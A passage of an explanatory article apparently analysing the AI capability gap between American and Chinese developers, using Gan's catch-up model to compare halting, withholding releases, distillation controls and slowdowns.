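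The chip rule probably had no effect on the December rankings, because developers had trained the Chinese models on the list largely or entirely before 19 November. It may matter a good deal for the models of 2027. Epoch AI had warned in April that American data-centre construction and export controls could widen the gap in the near term. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap might actually be widening.

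The safeguards may have contributed to the Chinese models' gain of only one point, but the rankings don't isolate their effect. A month is also too short to judge it, because measured lags look smallest just after a follower's release and gaps in points look largest just after a leader's. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by 11 November, and a follower that repeated Kimi K3's lag would not match it until late March 2027.

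## What happens if the leader stops releasing or stops developing?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models and delayed training its next one. These two measures have opposite effects on followers. A follower that keeps working will eventually catch up with a leader that stops developing. But if the leader stops releasing and continues its research, the follower has nothing new to learn from while the leader privately moves further ahead.

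If the leader stops developing, it stays ahead for the *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's level. This can be much longer than the lag. A follower six months behind would catch up in six months if it kept up its previous speed, but a follower that has been learning from the leader slows down as it runs out of things to learn.

### How long would a halted leader stay ahead?

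In a model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the follower gains *a* points of capability each month through its own research. It also closes a share *δ* of its gap to the leader each month, because knowledge spreads from the leader through distillation, copied techniques and other routes. If the gap is *G*, the follower gains *a* + *δG* points a month.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

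dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The follower's own research removes the same amount every month, while learning from the leader removes a fixed share of whatever is left. Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) = 0, or e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The catch-up time is therefore

T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The ratio *u* is the rate at which the follower was learning from the leader, divided by the rate at which it was making its own discoveries, both at the moment of the halt. The leader's share of the follower's progress was then u / (1 + u).

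Nobody can observe u directly, but Gan infers it from two lengths of time. Suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the halt, so that the leader's speed was also a + δG₀. The leader's lead in months was then L = G₀ / (a + δG₀), and dividing the catch-up time by it gives

T / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

The ratio of catch-up time to lead is 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, and it rises as u rises. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9, which means that about 80 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader.

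The last part of the catch-up takes so long because the follower slows down as the gap closes. Suppose we measure capability in months of the leader's normal progress, and the follower starts six units behind. At first it moves at one unit a month, of which it discovers 0.2 itself and learns 0.8 from the leader (δ is about 0.13). After six months it is 1.9 units behind and has slowed to 0.45 a month. After nine months it is 0.7 behind, and closing that gap takes another three months.

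### Two judgments and an inferred share

Gan took the estimates of six and 12 months from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, drew up in about a week. The document puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it gives no calculation for either figure.

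The AI Futures Project expects the catch-up to take longer than the lead because it believes much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan's equation turns this belief into a percentage. The 80 percent therefore isn't independent evidence that followers depend on the leader, because the 12-month figure already includes that assumption.

The result also changes a great deal within the project's own range.

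| Lead before the halt | Catch-up time | u | Share of progress from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

If we hold the catch-up time fixed, a shorter lag makes the follower look more dependent on the leader. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. With that lag and the 12-month catch-up time, the leader's share would be 98 percent. But if Moonshot got closer by improving its own research, it would also catch up with a halted leader sooner, so we would have to lower the 12 months too.

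Gan also runs a fuller version, in which computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up research, and gets a similar share, 81 percent. This version also implies that the follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. That seems too low. Parrack's 3.5-fold gap in computing power would put the follower at 29 percent, and Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai suggests under 10 percent.

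Research speed in Gan's model rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would work about 0.32 times as fast. Gan doesn't calculate that case but gives results on either side of it. A follower whose own research runs at 0.27 times the leader's speed gets 61 percent of its progress from the leader and takes 9.1 months to catch up. At 0.42 times the leader's speed, it gets 41 percent and takes 7.6 months. If computing power is a fair guide to research speed, a follower six months behind gets about half its progress from the leader and would catch up in eight or nine months. Followers may use their chips less well than leaders do, in which case the original figure of 12 months could still be right.

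### Learning only from released models

In Gan's model, the follower learns from whatever the leader has, including unreleased models. That assumption fits theft and gossip but not distillation. The following adaptation, which is not in Gan's paper, lets the follower learn only from the public frontier.

The leader advances at speed *g* and releases each model after a holding period of *h* months, so the public frontier is always gh behind the internal one. The follower gains a + δP a month, where *P* is its gap to the best released model. If P is large, the follower learns quickly and the gap shrinks. If P is small, the leader pulls away. The gap settles where the two speeds are equal:

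g = a + δP, so P = (g − a) / δ.

The gap to the internal frontier is larger by gh:

(g − a) / δ + gh.

With the numbers from the six-month example, the follower ends up six months behind the public frontier. If the leader holds its models for three months, the follower is nine months behind the internal frontier. (The follower releases its own models immediately here, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

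The holding period does not appear in the formula for P. If the leader starts holding its models for longer, the measured lag dips for a while and then returns to six months, even though the follower does a fifth of the work itself. In the long run this follower behaves like the fully dependent one in the earlier algebra. Its own research is slower than the leader's, so it would fall steadily behind without the leader's releases to learn from.

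### Halting and withholding

If the leader halts all development but still releases its last three months of finished work on schedule, the public frontier keeps rising for three months and then stops. The follower needs another 12 months to reach it, so 15 months after the halt, it has caught up with everything the leader has.

If the leader instead stops releasing models but continues its research, the follower takes 12 months to reach the last released model. By then the leader has added 12 months of work to the three it was already holding back, so the follower trails the leader's internal frontier by 15 months. After that, the follower has only its own research to draw on, and the gap grows by about 0.8 months every month.

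| Months since the decision | Halt: behind public frontier | Halt: behind internal frontier | Withholding: behind leader's last release | Withholding: behind internal frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 15 |
| 24 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −2.4 | 24.6 |

All the figures are in months of progress at the leader's former pace, and a negative number means that the follower is ahead. Under both policies, an outsider comparing released models would see the follower catch up within about a year and then take the lead. That impression is correct if the leader has stopped developing, but if it has only stopped releasing, the follower is really two years behind when it appears to be two months ahead.

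If the leader stops developing, power among developers becomes more balanced because several companies end up with models of similar strength, and governments can check this from the models on sale. If the leader keeps developing but stops releasing, the models on sale also look similar in strength, but one company, or one country, has capabilities that its rivals can neither match nor assess. Telling the two situations apart would require testing the internal models. The AI Futures Project proposes such testing for a different purpose. It would give outside evaluators access to unreleased models so that the government can check whether companies have slowed down.

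Another of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only after at least nine months had passed since they finished training it. They would probably sell models to the public before using them in their own research, reversing the usual order. This would reduce the advantage a leader gains from unreleased models, but followers would still get models to distill from as early as before.

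Two of the illustration's assumptions make withholding look more effective than it would probably be. The first is that nothing leaks. Suppose half of what the follower learns comes from the leader's internal frontier, through departing staff or stolen code, and half from releases. After the leader stops releasing, the gap settles at 12 months instead of growing indefinitely, because the follower learns more from leaks as the gap widens.

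The second assumption is that there is only one leader. If a second company is two months behind the first and still releases each model three months after building it, the follower can learn from those models instead. Its gap to the first company's internal frontier then rises from nine months to 11 and stops there. So the balance of power may depend on the least secretive of the leading companies, if that company can keep up after the first stops releasing. A single company that withholds its models mostly gives up sales. If all the leaders withheld theirs, by agreement or on government orders, followers would be in the position the table describes.

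### Could America gain a lead of one to two years?

Leaders could also keep releasing models but try to stop followers from learning from them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by getting around chip export controls and distilling American models. It says that if the United States and its allies stopped both, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

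Gan's model, in which a follower's steady lag is (g − a) / δ, allows a rough check. Chip controls would lengthen the lag by lowering *a*, the follower's own research, and distillation controls would do so by lowering *δ*, how much it learns from the leader. With the numbers above, halving *a* lengthens the lag from six months to only 6.8, while halving *δ* lengthens it to 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range.

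The lag would grow slowly. If diffusion had halved in May 2026, the lag would be a little over ten months by the start of 2028, the year Anthropic's scenarios describe. Even if the follower had stopped learning from American developers in May 2026, the lag would reach 12 months around the end of that year and would not reach 24 months until spring 2028. If the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed, which Parrack's figures would support, those dates move to spring 2027 and spring 2029.

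These calculations probably understate what chip controls can do. The model leaves out the computing power a follower needs to train on a rival's outputs or rebuild its techniques, so a shortage of chips would lower *δ* too. But *δ* covers every route by which knowledge spreads, and stopping distillation would not affect papers, job moves or open-weight models. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks attainable if distillation is the main route, while reaching the upper end by 2028 would require closing almost every route.

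The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario with a much shorter lead, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. In that scenario, China's developers steal algorithms and finished models but never close the gap, because the United States has far more computing power. Gan's model gives a similar result when *δ* stays high. This forecast and Anthropic's can both be right, since Anthropic's describes what would happen if the leaks stopped.

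Anthropic wants a long lead partly for safety reasons. It argues that companies in a close race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects that a government could put a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting, into use within weeks of having the model. If so, a few months' lead would matter a great deal, most of all while the model exists only inside a company.

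### What if only the leaders slowed down?

Most proposals for slowing AI development would have the leaders go more slowly and halt completely only as a stopgap, if at all. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued on 1 December 2026 that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down and China agreed to nothing, rather than how many months Chinese models are behind now.

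In Gan's model, the gap settles at (ν − a) / δ when the leader moves at a steady speed of *ν*. With the six-month numbers, a leader that halved its speed would see its advantage shrink gradually from 6 units to 2.2. The leader would take 4.5 months to cover 2.2 units at the new speed, so the measured lag would fall only from 6 months to 4.5. The catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 6.8. An observer who tracked only the lag would therefore miss much of the decline in the leader's advantage.

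The follower slows down too. The AI Futures Project counts this among the benefits of slowing American development, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Under these assumptions, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, which here is a fifth of the leader's old speed. In Gan's fuller version, the leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to about 0.9 percent and still stay barely ahead. That figure depends on the follower's research being improbably weak. If the follower's research were as fast as expected with a tenth of the leader's computing power, the leader could cut only to about 5 percent.

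How long a slowdown is safe therefore depends mostly on *a*, the follower's speed when it has no leader to learn from. tilmanr and Schaeffer would make distillation harder so that followers learn less. The main objection is that *a* isn't fixed, because followers would find substitutes for the models they could no longer learn from.

### Would followers replace their teachers?

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes this objection from experience, since Zyphra also distils other companies' models. The author argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples as good as those Western data companies sell, and suspects that Chinese developers distil because it is much cheaper than paying people and gives nearly the same quality. Like Lambert, the author thinks distilled examples are mostly a starting point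 for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this view for large models.

Followers could also learn from one another, as AI Proem says Chinese laboratories do by building on DeepSeek's open models. If four equally large followers shared all their results, they would have four times the computing power of one, and by Gan's square-root rule their research would be twice as fast.

Suppose followers doubled their own research speed, from 0.2 to 0.4 times the leader's, as soon as the leader stopped releasing. They would reach the leader's last released model in about 8 months instead of 12. After two years, they would trail the leader's internal frontier by 20.6 months instead of 24.6. Better substitutes would slow the gap's growth, but the gap would keep growing as long as the followers' research was slower than the leader's.

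To stop falling behind, followers would need to match the leader's speed without its help, and the main obstacle is computing power. Human experts can write examples to replace a teacher model's, but reinforcement learning and experiments require chips, and the leaders have several times as many. Open-weight models could serve as teachers for a while, but they would also improve more slowly if their developers had been learning from the leader.

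The objection is stronger against a plan that relies on distillation controls to make a slowdown safe. A leader at half speed needs followers whose own research is slower than that. Parrack's figure of 3.5 times the computing power implies that a Chinese laboratory's own research is already slightly more than half as fast as the leader's at full speed. In that case, a follower that lost all its teacher models would still slowly gain on a leader that had halved its speed, and would gain faster if it improved its own methods. The loss of some teachers in November 2026 reportedly caused a delay of a month or two, though other causes contributed. That effect is too small and too recent to show how well followers can adapt.

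### Is parity in models parity in power?

In Gan's model, a leader that halted until the follower caught up could regain most of its lead. A year after restarting at its old speed, it would be 4.8 months ahead, because the follower would again be progressing mainly by learning from it. In the fuller version of the model, the follower overtakes a leader that waits three years, but the leader is still first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, in month 39.6, because of the computing power it built up while waiting.

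Parrack estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times as much computing power as China. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to deploy (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Comparing only the models' test scores would miss this advantage. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, likewise thinks that people who expect an American slowdown to hand China victory misjudge what Beijing can do.

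These arguments assume that a temporary lead does no lasting harm. If a country could use a few months of superior cyber or military capability to cripple its rival's data centres, the rival's larger stock of chips might not save it. The arguments also assume that the leader would notice it was losing ground in time to speed up again, which is harder if followers hold back their best models too.

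If both countries agree to pause, neither stands still alone, but the protection this gives weakens over time. The capability gap stays the same while computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly broke the agreement would catch up faster the later it started. In Gan's calculations, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

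A follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it would catch up even sooner, in 4.4 months. Gan estimates that deterring this follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the dependent follower. An independent follower makes the balance of power more stable, because the leader can't upset that balance by stopping its releases, but each side also has less time to respond if the other breaks a promise.
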